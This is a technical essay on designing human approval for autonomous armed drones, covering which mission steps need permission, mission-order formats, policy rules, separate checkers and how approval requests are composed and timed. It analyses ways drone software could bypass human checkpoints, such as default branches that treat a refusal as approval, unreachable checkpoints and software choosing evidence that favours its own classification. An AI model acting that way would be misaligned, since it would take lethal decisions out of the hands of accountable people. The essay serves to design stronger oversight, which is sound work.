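**Legal duty** comes first because it can only make the requirement stricter. If law, policy or orders reserve a step for a particular person, the system needs that person's permission, even when getting it is slow or inconvenient. The designer can then move on to the next step of the mission.

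**Reversibility** depends on what it would take to undo a step and how long the chance to undo it would last. A camera can swing back in a second. An aircraft that leaves its search area can return, but the launcher may have driven away by then. An irreversible step that could cause serious harm, such as a death or an international incident, should need permission even if no order mentions it. Irreversibility alone isn't enough to require permission, since even burning fuel is irreversible.

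**The effect on later choices** differs from reversibility, because a step can be reversible and still narrow what people can do afterwards. For example, an aircraft circling a suspicious truck can stop at any moment, but after forty minutes it may lack the fuel to follow the real launcher when another aircraft finds it. The chaff contract responds to this kind of loss. The test is whether someone could still say no at the next step without losing much.

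**Who holds the better information** mainly determines whether the system should consult a person or only notify them. Consultation is worthwhile if the person may know something that could change the decision, either a fact, such as a report from another unit, or a priority, such as a commander's wish to keep the whole area under watch. The aircraft usually know more about their own fuel and positions. If the designer cannot name anything the person might add, the system should not ask and should, at most, send a notification. Notifications are for events the operator will need to know about to understand later requests or spot trouble.

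**The time available** comes last because it is the test most open to abuse. A shortage of time changes how people can agree, but it should not change who must agree. If a step needs permission and nobody could answer in time, a commander can authorise it in advance or accept that the aircraft will sometimes miss its chance. If the step needs only consultation and is easy to undo, the designer can let silence mean "proceed". Miller points out that people cannot inspect or approve some decisions, such as individual flight-control commands, because of the form they come in, so the machine must make them. If a designer says the same of weapon release, the design should be re-examined.

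Sometimes the tests conflict. An aircraft with a failing engine may have to drop a bomb before landing. The drop can't be undone, which favors asking permission, but the aircraft may have less than a minute. Before take-off, a commander can avoid this conflict by naming empty areas where an aircraft in trouble may drop its bombs without asking.

Stopping an attack rarely harms anyone the way a strike does, and the law of war sometimes requires it. An aircraft should therefore be allowed to stop without asking the operator first, and report it afterwards. If it needed permission, it would have to continue the attack whenever the link was broken.

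### The launcher mission, sorted

The table applies the tests to the mission with four armed aircraft and one operator.

| Phase | Step | Sorting | What decides it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Keep apart and fly around a storm | Free action | The aircraft have the better information | No request |
| Transit | Cross a border that orders forbid | Permission, from a headquarters | Legal duty | Stay on this side |
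| Search | Begin the search | Notification | The operator needs to follow the mission | Carry on |
| Search | Divide the area among the aircraft | Free action | Easy to reverse | No request |
| Search | Take two aircraft off the search to follow a likely launcher | Consultation | The operator may have other reports | Proceed |
| Tracking | Pass the vehicle from one camera to the next | Free action | Easy to reverse | No request |
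| Tracking | Switch on a targeting radar | Permission if orders restrict it, otherwise consultation | Legal duty, or later choices, since the crew may detect it and flee | Leave it off |
| Attack | Move close enough to strike | Permission | Later choices | Keep following from a distance |
| Attack | Release a weapon | Permission, from whoever may approve this strike | Legal duty where orders reserve it, and reversibility in any case | Do not release |
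| Attack | Release a second weapon | New permission, unless the first clearly covered it | The same as for the first weapon | Do not release |
| Attack | Break off because a bus has pulled up | Free action, then notification | Stopping does little harm and the law may demand it | Break off |
| Return | Turn for home when fuel is low | Notification | The aircraft have the better information | Carry on |
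| Return | Leave a surviving launcher unwatched | Consultation | Later choices | Leave when fuel reaches the safe minimum |
| Return | Drop an unused bomb because an engine is failing | Permission, given before take-off for named areas | Reversibility, with too little time to ask | Drop it only in a named area |

If all goes smoothly, people have to answer four requests: about following the vehicle, the radar, moving in and the release. That is manageable for a mission that may last hours. The first three also give the operator a reason to study the vehicle before anyone has to decide whether to destroy it.

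Several entries would change with the circumstances. If the other two aircraft had already gone home, following the vehicle would end the search. The commander might want to require permission for that, since it would amount to a change of goal. If intelligence officers had confirmed the launcher's position a minute earlier, and the commander had ordered the aircraft to follow it on sight, a notification would be enough. A designer should record the reason for each entry beside it, so that whoever revises the table later can see when the reason no longer holds.

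### When moving in all but decides the strike

The move into attack position is the entry most open to dispute. It involves no weapon release, little law applies to it, and the aircraft can always turn back. Many designers would require only consultation here and let the aircraft proceed if no one replied.

Before the aircraft close in, they are following the launcher from a distance and its crew has noticed nothing. The operator can wait for another report, ask a headquarters for advice or leave the matter for an hour, and lose little by doing so. When the aircraft close in, the crew hears them and starts the engine. The operator then receives a request to release a weapon, with the launcher about to drive off and the aircraft running low on fuel. The operator can still refuse, but would probably lose the launcher. The approach has created the urgency that is now a reason to strike. If the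 aircraft closed in because no one replied to them, nobody chose to put the operator in that position.

BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) shows, apparently without meaning to, how preparing for an action can make it harder to refuse. The British arms manufacturer imagines a team of drones hunting mobile air-defence systems. The drones find a target, work out the safest route, pick the best drone for the strike and calculate the odds of success. They then stop because a person must make the next decision. BAE Systems presents the pause as proof that autonomy can leave the right decisions in human hands. But the operator had originally instructed the drones to "position assets in readiness to proceed", so they may already have moved into position by the time they pause.

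The schemes described above suggest stricter treatment. Turning a search into an attack changes the goal, and COMPACT assigns changes of goal to a different authority than changes of means. Miller's ceiling covers any task that involves weapon release, including an attack phase. Read literally, the ceiling also covers the whole mission, but a commander approved the mission by ordering it.

One drawback of a second permission request is the delay, since a launcher can pack up and leave within minutes. Two requests may also weaken each other, because someone approving the approach may think that the real decision comes later, and someone approving the release may feel that it has already been made.

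Planners can often do better by limiting the initial commitment. They can set a holding point where the crew can't hear the aircraft and from which it can still turn back easily. Moving to that point requires only consultation, while going any closer requires permission. The phase that requires permission then begins where people's choices start to narrow, which may not match the phase boundary in the software.

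A designer can find that point by comparing how much would be lost by refusing to strike just before the move and just after it. Consultation is enough if the losses are about the same, but if the loss is much greater after the move, the system should need permission from the person who could approve the strike. Otherwise an operator's decision, or a message nobody answered, could take away a general's options before the general had heard of the target.

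This matters less when a commander has already chosen that particular launcher and ordered its destruction, since the approach then carries out a person's decision. The problem is most serious when the software found the target itself, because the move into position may be the first chance anyone has had to ask whether to attack it.

### What combat aircraft programmes reserve for people

Combat aircraft programmes are clearest about reserving the final decision to strike for a human, and they say much less about the earlier steps. In QinetiQ's trial with the Tornado, the pilot authorised the attacks and also sent the uncrewed aircraft into the search area, received their pictures and ranked the targets, according to FlightGlobal, while software shared out the work. Ranking the targets matters here because it involved the pilot before the final decision to strike.

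The most prominent current programme is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In October 2026 the Air Force showed that an F-22 pilot could direct one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, from the cockpit (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). F-22s will be the first aircraft to control these drones from the air, according to Trevithick (2026) in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*. A rival design, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has since fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

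These tests provide limited evidence about human approval. A pilot who has "tactical control" of a drone might approve each shot or only tell the drone where to fly. With a digital target, no one had to decide whether to destroy a real aircraft.

The Americans' general practice is still the best guide to which decisions they reserve for people. If Just Security is right that they authorise no fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, a person selects the targets these drones attack, though perhaps long before a drone fires. Anduril's chief executive gave an assurance that the operator makes the final call, but it was about the Altius, a different drone.

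BAE Systems is more specific about how software might enforce a reserved decision. In its design, some parts of the software react almost instantly, for instance to avoid a collision, while others take longer to work out tactics or revise the plan. A separate layer with fixed rules checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, the limits of the area and the human authorisation it needs. This design is sound because quick reactions must pass the same check as slower plans. However, it is a manufacturer's description of an imaginary mission, and BAE Systems does not specify who gives the authorisation or what the drones do if no answer comes.

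Any list of reserved decisions is likely to change during an aircraft's life. White argued that operational flexibility calls for a command interface with variable autonomy. The same aircraft might need approval for every shot while patrolling a tense border, and fewer approvals in a war at sea. White added that the division of decisions determines what information the aircraft and the operator must exchange. If a commander decides that a step now requires permission instead of notification, the aircraft must therefore send enough information for someone to judge that step, which may be far more than the one-line message that was enough before.

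## Writing the conditions into orders and software

Listing weapon release in a table as an action that needs permission lets people know what to expect, but it doesn't prevent an aircraft from releasing a weapon. Someone still has to write software that blocks the release, recognises valid permission and gives the aircraft something else to do if permission never comes. Designers can easily neglect this fallback, and a mistake in it can cause the aircraft to treat a refusal as permission.

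### Orders written as tasks

The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, puts the condition into the mission order. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes how planners divide a mission into tasks, draw them as a diagram, and write out the diagram in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language. This is a structured format that people can read and software can convert into commands for many kinds of vehicle.

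Every task ends in success, failure or exception, and the order names the next task for each result. The vehicle has some freedom in how it does a task, such as which search pattern it flies, but it cannot choose the next task.

Planners can attach constraints to one task or to the whole mission. A constraint may be a restriction, such as staying a kilometre away from other ships, a permission the vehicle needs, or a point where a person has to step in. Exceptions exist mainly to handle constraints, because a vehicle that is about to break one has not simply failed at its task and may need to do something different next. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), an exception can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it has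 succeeded.

The researchers came to this simple format through experience. In the 1990s they built Phoenix, a small robot submarine that chose its next step by reasoning from rules and facts. It worked at sea, but they realised that nobody could prove, in general, that such reasoning would carry out a given mission correctly. Its successor, Aries, used fixed branches, so they could check every possible outcome. The sea trials support the branching but not the permissions, because neither submarine had ethical constraints. The researchers added those later and have demonstrated them in simulation.

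### A drone among pirates

The school has published four standard ("canonical") missions. In two, a drone helps rescue people at sea, and in the other two it may have to use lethal force. *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml* (Brutzman, 2019) sets out the order for a drone that protects a merchant ship from pirates in small boats.

The drone finds the ship and follows it from beyond the range of small arms, sending reports. If new orders arrive, it moves to a warning phase. It contacts the operational commander to confirm its authority, then tries to identify every vessel nearby as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. It photographs the boats and sends its conclusions to the commander, who must approve them "before proceeding further". The drone can then warn the pirates by loudspeaker, siren, flashing light, smoke or radio, and attack them if they attack.

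The table shows where five of the tasks lead.

| Task | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for new orders while tracking | Start the warning phase | Keep tracking | Return for recovery |
| Confirm authority with the commander | Identify the vessels | Identify the vessels | Return for recovery |
| Get the commander's approval of the identifications | Prepare to warn the pirates | Go back to tracking | Return for recovery |
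| Judge whether the pirates are attacking | Attack | Stay close and report | Return for recovery |
| Check for new orders after the warnings | Fire a warning shot | Keep watching the pirates | Go back to tracking |

If the commander refuses to approve the identifications, the task fails and the drone goes back to following the merchant ship. This is a good branch because the drone is still there if the situation gets worse, and it can't attack without going through the same approval step again.

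An unanswered request is harder to classify. If the software treats it as an exception, as the 2017 definition suggests, the drone flies home and leaves the merchant ship unwatched, whereas if it counts as a failure, the drone keeps tracking. The order gives many tasks a duration of 6,000 seconds but sets none for this approval, so the planner has not settled how long the drone should wait. A designer who uses this format should set a time limit and specify which branch the drone follows when it expires.

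### When failure means carry on

The earlier task, confirming the drone's authority, is less safe because its entry in the order has no failure branch. Under the default rule in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019), a missing failure branch leads to the same next step as success. In a translation of the pirate mission into the programming language Prolog, built on a design by McGhee, a drone that fails to confirm its authority goes on to identify the vessels, as if it had succeeded.

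The default saves planners some writing and is harmless when the task is to take a photograph. When the task is to ask a person for permission, the default treats a refusal as approval. In the pirate mission, the later approval limits the damage. A designer should still require all three branches for every task that contacts a person, and the software should reject an order that lacks one. The Naval Postgraduate School's mission software has an option that warns users when a mission is "dangerously under-specified", and a permission task without a failure branch should trigger that warning.

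The commander confirms that the drone has identified the boats correctly, but the diagram by Brutzman and McGhee labels this same task as the one required to authorise lethal force. A commander who confirms that the boats are pirates has therefore approved an attack that may come much later, when the drone judges that the pirates have attacked. After a first attack, the branches can lead to a second without another approval. Oddly, if the drone fires a warning shot, it must get the identifications approved again.

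The order also contains a task in which people watching the attack can interrupt it, but no branch in the file leads to that task, so the drone will never reach it by following its orders. The commander may still be able to intervene, since the diagrams allow human controllers to choose the drone's next task.

Another problem is that some of the most important information appears only in text meant for people. The phrase "Use of Lethal Force is authorized" is only a description, so software that reads the structure of the order finds an attack task with no condition attached. The warning shot and the real attack contain the same attack instruction, word for word, and differ only in the titles and comments around it. Brutzman and colleagues wanted an order that people and machines would interpret in the same way, but the software can't distinguish these two acts as a person would.

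### A checkpoint that the swarm never reaches

The fourth mission is a starker example of the same point. Attackers have secretly attached transmitters to a hospital ship in port so that it gives off threatening signals, hoping that a swarm of defensive drones will sink it. In the intended version, the drones move towards the source, identify what is there and ask the operational commander to confirm the counterattack. They attack if the commander says yes, and fall back and search for the real intruders if the commander says no. If an exception occurs, they go to recovery.

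Brutzman (2020), in *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml*, wrote this order to show how a human check prevents a mistaken attack. In the published version, dated 16 February 2020, the task of moving towards the threat leads directly to the attack, so the drones skip both the identification and the human checkpoint. The cause seems to be a single wrong number, 27 where the planner presumably meant 25.

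The default rule makes this worse. The task of moving towards the threat has no failure branch, so drones that failed to get there would also go on to attack. The task before it, listening for threatening signals, has no failure branch either, so the drones would set off even if it failed.

This is a research example, and there is no sign that anyone loaded it into an armed drone. It is still useful evidence because careful people wrote it specifically to prevent such an attack. The software follows the numbers, but someone reading the titles in order would see a human checkpoint just before the attack and feel reassured.

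### What the ontology checks before launch

To find errors of this kind, the school's researchers built an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them that a program can draw inferences from. Its concepts include missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and vehicle features. Before launch, planners convert the order into these terms and run a program that checks it for contradictions and gaps.

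Some of the rules concern the structure of the order. A mission must have exactly one starting task, each result of a task can lead to only one next task, and the vehicle must be able to reach every task from the start. Other rules match the order to the vehicle, which must be able to perform every task and detect when it is about to break any of the constraints. Suppose an order requires a drone to ask for permission before it attacks anything within a kilometre of a hospital. If the drone has no map of hospitals and no other way to recognise them, the order should fail the check, because the drone could not detect when it needed permission.

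Planners can also query the ontology, for instance to list every branch or to check whether the order follows the rules of engagement. Brutzman and colleagues compare this to the review a human commander does before approving an order.

The rule that every task must be reachable should catch the faults in both missions. In the hospital ship order, no branch leads from the start to the identification, the checkpoint, the fallback or the search for intruders. In the pirate order, no branch leads to the task that lets people interrupt the attack. Both faults remain in the published files, which suggests that orders should have to pass such a check before launch, rather than leaving it optional for planners.

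Reaching the checkpoint is also not enough, because another route may bypass it. A stronger rule would require every route from launch to an attack to pass through the success branch of a permission task. The pirate mission satisfies this rule, but the hospital ship mission breaks it. A program can test this quickly by deleting the success branch of the permission task and checking whether any route to the attack remains.

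Checking an order against an ontology can't show whether the vehicle's sensors are good enough, whether the commander will understand the request, or whether the planner put the permission requirement in the right place. For example, an order that requires permission to identify a boat but not to sink it could pass every structural check.

### Rules about what is allowed and what is required

A mission order has to mention permission at each point where it applies. KAoS, a set of software services from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, instead uses standing rules that apply to an action wherever it occurs in a mission. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues call these rules policies in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*. They divide them into authorisations, which state what a robot may or may not do in a given situation, and obligations, which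 state what it must or need not do.

The difference between permission and consultation fits these two types well. For weapon release in the imagined launcher mission, a designer would write a negative authorisation:

*An aircraft may not release a weapon unless the approving authority has approved that release.*

This blocks the act until approval arrives. But on its own, it would leave the aircraft circling without requesting approval, so the designer also needs an obligation to send the request once the aircraft has a target.

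For taking two aircraft off the search to follow a vehicle, the designer would begin with an obligation:

*Before leaving the search to follow a vehicle, the aircraft must ask the operator.*

This rule only requires the aircraft to ask the operator; it doesn't forbid them to follow the vehicle. Further rules must specify how long they wait and what happens if the operator objects or doesn't reply. One such rule might forbid them to follow that vehicle if the operator objects within thirty seconds.

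A designer who wrote only an obligation to request permission for weapon release would therefore make a serious mistake, because the aircraft could request the general's permission and then fire without waiting for the answer.

A demonstration for the US Office of Naval Research used both types of rule. One person supervised four robots searching for a clear lane for an amphibious landing. If a robot found an object that it couldn't classify, it had an obligation to get help. If the robots lost communications, the network software could move them to restore the link, but a policy required the supervisor's approval because an unexpected move might alarm the supervisor or disrupt the search. This second rule is a problem when the broken link is the one to the supervisor, because the robots then need approval before they can restore the link that would carry it.

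The supervisor could also add rules during the mission. After the robots found a lane, the supervisor added a policy closing the area where landing craft would gather, and the returning robots drove around it. When rules of engagement change, a commander could likewise forbid strikes near a town without having programmers rewrite the planning software.

In another demonstration, for NASA, an astronaut asked a robot to take a picture. The robot was too far away, and a policy forbade it to move, so the request failed. Other policies then obliged the robot to tell the astronaut and, if the astronaut agreed, to try passing the job to a second robot. The ban on one part of the task had stopped the larger task. In the same way, a rule on weapon release would still apply to an aircraft ordered to destroy a launcher, even though the order didn't repeat the rule.

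Rules can contradict one another, especially when several people write them. KAoS finds these conflicts using a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. KAoS resolves some conflicts automatically and refers the rest to the people who wrote the rules. For weapon release, it would be safer to decide in advance that a prohibition always overrides a permission.

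A component called Kaa can change the rules by itself within limits that people have defined. In a transport security project, it detected a fire inside a closed area and let robots in to help. That is reasonable for a robot that might put out a fire, but neither such a component nor PACT's automatic changes of level should be able to affect approvals for weapon release.

### COMPACT's agreement for entering new airspace

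COMPACT, the project that sends changes of goal, changes of means and single acts to different authorities, uses formal agreements. An agreement lists preconditions, all of which must be true before the aircraft may act. The one for entering new airspace has three. The mission must allow the change, the approver must agree, and the aircraft must be able to meet any restrictions that the approver adds. In symbols, this can take the form:

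Enter(*z*) only if Allows(*m*, *z*) ∧ Approves(*p*, *z*, *R*) ∧ CanMeet(*a*, *R*)

Here *z* is the new airspace, *m* the mission, *p* the approver, *a* the aircraft and *R* the set of restrictions. The sign ∧ means "and", so a single false condition keeps the aircraft out.

The first condition prevents one person's approval from replacing another's. An air traffic controller may allow a drone to cross a border that its commander has forbidden it to cross. The controller's approval satisfies the second condition but not the first.

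The third condition allows approval with restrictions. For example, a controller might let the drone in if it stays below 3,000 metres and leaves within ten minutes. A controller who could only answer yes or no might have to refuse a flight that would be harmless within those limits. If there are no restrictions, *R* is empty and the third condition is automatically true.

A restricted approval is permission for a narrower act than the one the drone proposed. If the controller approves entry for ten minutes and the drone needs fifteen to cross the area, it doesn't have permission to enter, but it can propose a different route or ask for more time. The software also has to test the restrictions together, because a drone that can meet a time limit and a speed limit separately may not be able to meet both at once.

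The drone must meet these conditions at the border and keep obeying the restrictions once it is inside. The software therefore has to update the drone's permission state, the set of actions it may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. Flying at 2,500 metres is in that set for ten minutes and is then removed. If a headwind slows the drone too much for it to leave in time, the assumption behind the approval has failed, and the drone should turn back or ask again while it still has time.

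The same form works for weapon release. A general might approve a strike on the launcher with the smaller of two bombs, and only while the launcher stays in open desert. An aircraft that carries only the larger bomb fails the third condition. So does one that can't tell whether the launcher has left the desert, because it can't reliably obey a limit it can't detect. The school's ontology has a similar rule about constraints that runs before launch, but a general can add a restriction during a mission, so the aircraft then has to make the comparison in flight.

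### Why the check belongs outside the planner

The planner is the software that works out routes, divides tasks among aircraft and proposes attacks. It has to take the rules about permission into account, but COMPACT puts the check itself in separate, simpler software that engineers can certify.

Certification means showing an independent authority that software does what it should under the conditions it will meet. This is hard for a planner, which may compare thousands of possible plans, use machine learning and change with every update. The checker is much simpler. Three true-or-false preconditions give eight combinations, only one of which lets the aircraft enter, and engineers can test all eight. If they replace the planner next year, they don't have to prove the checker's logic again, as long as the two still exchange the same information.

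In its imagined drone mission, BAE Systems contrasts the checking layer with "another AI making recommendations". The layer is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict. This makes it possible to reconstruct later why an aircraft did or didn't act.

KAoS gives each robot a component called the Guard, which stores the current policies and checks actions against them. Each check takes about ten milliseconds. Because the policies are stored on the robot, the prohibitions still apply if it loses contact with its base. The Guard also works with robots from different manufacturers, whose own code may contain no such rules.

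A separate check can also catch human mistakes. Johnson and colleagues recall an accident in which an uncrewed aircraft received an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the speed limit for taxiing, but the aircraft had no information about it and carried out the command. A checker that screened only the planner's proposals would have let this command through, so the checker should screen commands from people too. The exception is an order to stop an attack, which should always get through.

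A separate planner without access to the rules will waste time on plans that the checker rejects. Designers can reduce the waste by giving it access, as KAoS does, while leaving the decision to the checker. They also have to make sure that every command goes through the checker, because a planner that can send commands directly to the bomb rack could release a weapon even when the checker has rejected the plan.

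The checker also needs its own evidence that a person said yes. If it relies on the planner's message that the general has approved, an error in the planner can make both fail. The approval should go to the checker in a form that shows who gave it and what it covers. Brutzman and colleagues recommend digital signatures and encryption for messages between commanders and vehicles. A signature would let the checker confirm that an approval came from the general's terminal and was not altered in transit, but it would not show that the general had read it.

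### Missed signals and missing rules

However well a rule is written, it works only if the aircraft detects the situation that triggers it. Suppose the rule is to ask a senior officer before striking a vehicle with civilians nearby. If the camera mistakes a shadow for a bus, the officer receives a needless request. Missing a real bus is far more serious and much harder to notice, because the aircraft sends no request and nobody learns that it should have.

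It is better to require permission for every weapon release that needs a person's judgment than to make the requirement depend on what the sensors detect. Sensor errors can then still mislead the approving authority, but they can't prevent the request. Conditions that depend on sensing are better suited to adding a second safeguard, such as sending the request to a general instead of the operator.

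The pirate mission shows how much a neat diagram can leave unspecified. Whether the drone attacks depends on the task of judging whether the pirates are attacking. In Brutzman's file, that task contains only an instruction to monitor transmissions, with the note "Contact pirates". Someone would still have to build software that can distinguish a boat closing in to attack from one coming to surrender, and every step after that branch depends on it.

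Some situations will have no rule. The launcher might drive onto a ferry full of passengers, or its crew might climb out and wave a white sheet. KAoS allows any action that no current policy covers. That is practical for robots that beep and take photographs, but it also allows actions nobody thought of. For weapons, borders and anything else that could cause serious harm, the safer default is to forbid every action that no rule expressly permits. The aircraft will then sometimes fail to act when it should, and designers should accept this for weapon release. They can keep the permissive default for cameras and most flying.

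The Naval Postgraduate School's exception branch offers a middle course, since a vehicle can leave its task and return for recovery even if the planners never foresaw the problem it ran into. But the vehicle has to detect that something is wrong. If an aircraft's software mistakes the ferry for a stretch of road, the aircraft will report that it has found the launcher and follow the branch marked success.

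## Composing and timing the request

An aircraft that needs an answer before it acts has to send a person enough information to judge the proposed action, early enough for them to think about it. More evidence takes longer to send and study, and a target such as a mobile launcher can drive away in the meantime.

### What a request has to contain

A request should describe the proposed step so narrowly that a yes can't cover anything else. Dudek and Schulte, in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, describe the tasks a fighter pilot gives to accompanying drones. A task has an action, a target, success criteria and constraints, such as a time limit. A request from the aircraft to the person needs much the same parts.

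Dudek and Schulte represent every target as a point, a moving point, a line or an area, and this choice affects what a person has approved. If a truck-mounted launcher is represented as a moving point, approval to strike it still applies after the truck drives off. If it is represented as a fixed point, the approval covers that location even after the truck has left, and a school bus may have stopped there by the time the bomb lands. The request should therefore name the vehicle as the target and add the open desert as an area constraint, so that the approval ends if the truck leaves that area.

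The evidence should include whatever counts against the proposal, such as a part of the truck that no camera has recorded. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that manuals for supervising such aircraft should express risk as a probability instead of relying on gut instinct. A score of 80 per cent helps only if about 80 of every 100 vehicles given that score, in similar light and under similar netting, turned out to be launchers. If nobody has checked this, it is better to describe what the camera recorded and leave the number out.

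Designers can easily forget to include in the request what happens if it is refused. In Myers and Morley's disaster-relief scheme, the software tries its next plan after a refusal, so an aircraft built that way might propose a missile after the general refuses a bomb. If the general can see that the aircraft will keep following the truck and has fuel for another 25 minutes, refusing looks less risky. A warning that the launcher may fire on a city puts pressure on the general, so the request should include it only if intelligence supports it.

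A request also needs a reply deadline, after which an answer is no longer useful, and an expiry time, after which an approval is no longer valid. If a general approves a request within ten seconds but the aircraft needs four minutes to reach its release point, the approval will be based on information more than four minutes old by the time the aircraft gets there. The approval should lapse after a short fixed time, or sooner if one of the facts behind it changes.

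The request must identify who may answer. Jon Platts, who led QinetiQ's research on autonomous systems, told a conference that the decisions reserved for people would probably change with the mission and the campaign, and possibly from day to day (FlightGlobal, 2006). The software should therefore look up the approving authority in the current orders each time it composes a request.

LimeCloud's *approval request*, a specification from a small civil software project, gives each request a permanent identifier and a status that distinguishes "expired" from "denied". The identifier is especially important for weapons, because if the aircraft replaces a request after a bus arrives, a late yes to the old version must not release the bomb. LimeCloud also allows answers besides yes and no, including "modify", "escalate" and "request more info". These would all suit a strike, but planners should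 remove the option to approve a whole scope of actions, since it could turn one weapon release into several.

### Two requests from the launcher mission

The table contrasts a request to release a weapon with a request to move from search to tracking. The details are invented.

| | Weapon release (permission) | Search to tracking (consultation) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed step | Aircraft 3 drops one small bomb on the truck it has followed since 14:05 | Aircraft 1 and 2 stop searching and follow a long vehicle under netting |
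| Evidence | A close view and a wide view, both under 20 seconds old; nearest house 400 metres away; no view of the far side of the truck | One close view; position and heading; half the search area would go unwatched for about 40 minutes |
| If the answer is no | Aircraft 3 keeps following from a distance, with fuel for 25 minutes | Both aircraft keep searching and record where they saw the vehicle |
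| Reply deadline | 14:32, when the truck could reach a village | 45 seconds, after which the vehicle could reach a wood |
| How long a yes lasts | 60 seconds, or until the truck leaves the open road or anyone comes within 200 metres | Until the aircraft lose the vehicle or the operator recalls them |
| Who may answer | The commander who may approve strikes in open desert | The operator on duty |
| If nobody answers | No release | The aircraft follow the vehicle |

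The weapon release request is mostly about the truck and its surroundings, because a mistake there would kill people. The phase-change request has to cover the area the aircraft would leave as thoroughly as the vehicle it would follow. An operator who received only the picture might agree that the vehicle looks like a launcher and never consider that half the search area would go unwatched.

Both requests are easy to write badly. "Target confirmed, engage?" hides the fact that only software has confirmed the target. "Proceed to next phase?" leaves the operator to remember what the next phase involves.

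For PACT, Taylor and colleagues planned five degrees of prominence for messages to the pilot, from "background" to "compelling". A weapon release request should be hard to miss, but its display shouldn't make approving it easier than refusing it. PACT's table of levels lists advance advice at level 3, where the computer needs authorisation, but only feedback at level 4, where it acts unless the pilot revokes the action. If silence counts as consent to a consultation request, advance information is needed just as much, because people can't sensibly stop an action they don't know about.

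### Choosing pictures for a narrow link

In QinetiQ's Tornado trial, the uncrewed aircraft sent their pictures to the pilot over high-frequency (HF) radio, according to FlightGlobal. HF radio has a long range but carries little data. Platts had warned before the trial that keeping a person in the loop across several aircraft could require a lot of bandwidth. QinetiQ addressed this by putting software agents between the person and the aircraft.

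Over a link that carries 9,600 bits a second, a compressed photograph of 60 kilobytes (480,000 bits) takes 50 seconds to send, and three take two and a half minutes. A small crop of 6 kilobytes takes five seconds, and a few lines of text take less than one. The aircraft should send the text first so that the approving authority can check the position against a map while the pictures arrive.

The best pictures to send are those that could change the person's answer. Suppose the software puts the odds at 4 to 1 that a truck is a launcher rather than a fuel tanker. A side view that would look the same for either vehicle leaves the odds unchanged, however sharp it is. If a rear view shows a launch rail, and a rail is ten times as likely to be seen on a launcher as on a tanker, the odds rise to 40 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If it instead shows a hose fitting that is ten times as likely on a tanker,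 the odds fall to 4 to 10, or about 29 per cent. The rear view is therefore the better one to send first.

For weapon release, the person also has to judge who is nearby, so the request needs both a wide view and a close crop, each marked with the time and camera direction. A frame 500 pixels wide that covers 250 metres has half a metre to a pixel, so a person seen from above fills only one or two pixels. A crop covering 50 metres with the same number of pixels could show people beside the truck, but it would leave out a bus 100 metres up the road. A request to move to tracking may need only one crop and a position, because the operator mainly has to compare the sighting with other reports.

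The software that classified the truck shouldn't choose the pictures without restriction, because it may select only those that support its classification. A simple safeguard is to require it to send the picture that least supports the classification, and to let the person ask for another view.

QinetiQ's control station on the One-Eleven airliner included a laser imaging sensor with automated identification, for a final check of the target before an attack. If a slow link carried only the software's label and not the image, the approving authority would have to trust the identification without being able to check it. If the link can't carry a usable picture, and nobody on the human side has another view of the target, the aircraft shouldn't request weapon release.

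### How QinetiQ's first design blocked and asked

In QinetiQ's first design, the software stopped at a step that needed approval, sent a request with a time limit and waited. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a designer who copies this approach has to give the aircraft something to do while the software waits, such as circling at a holding point.

The planner also allowed for "operator delay" by scheduling time for the person to answer. Suppose an aircraft will reach its release point at 14:30. With a two-minute allowance, it sends the request by 14:28 and keeps flying towards the release point while the person decides. Without an allowance, any time the person spends deciding makes the aircraft late. If the allowance is too long, the evidence is out of date by the time the aircraft can act.

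A delay to one aircraft can also disrupt the others. If one aircraft is to jam a radar while a second drops a bomb, the jamming has to wait when approval for the bomb is late. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) criticises systems that can only wait for a person or act alone, because waiting may make them fail at their part of a joint action and acting alone may lead to a bad decision. The allowance for delay therefore belongs in the plan that all four aircraft share.

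QinetiQ's design had three settings for a request:

- *Approved at once* makes the step a free action, or a notification if the operator still sees the message.
- *Approved after a delay* makes it a consultation request with "proceed" as its timeout default.
- *Rejected after a delay* is the only one of the three that works for a permission request.

These settings let planners change how much freedom the aircraft have without rewriting the plan. But for any step that needs permission, the software should offer only "rejected after a delay", so that planners can't remove the requirement by selecting the wrong setting.

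### When nobody answers

It is usually best to treat a permission request as denied if no one answers it within a set time. If the request stayed open indefinitely, a general returning to the desk could approve a strike based on twenty-minute-old information. Keeping the request open is reasonable when the evidence changes slowly, as with a request to cross a border, provided the software rechecks the facts before the aircraft moves.

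Automatically rejecting a request at the deadline fails if the general is on the phone to a legal adviser and about to answer. A button that extends the deadline without approving anything would solve this, as long as the aircraft can wait. Automatic rejection also fails if nobody replies and the launcher escapes or fires, unless a commander authorised the strike in advance. The aircraft could also repeat its request every minute until someone gives in, so it should ask again only if the evidence has changed or a different person can answer.

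If a consultation request goes unanswered, "proceed" is a suitable default for steps that are easy to undo, but dropping the proposal is safer for steps that would narrow later choices. Silence doesn't show that anyone considered the proposal. Scerri and colleagues note that software that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the person has read it. The time limit should start when the request appears on the operator's screen and pause if the operator asks for another picture. Even an attentive operator may defer to the machine, and Cummings and Mitchell found evidence of this automation bias in systems that acted unless vetoed.

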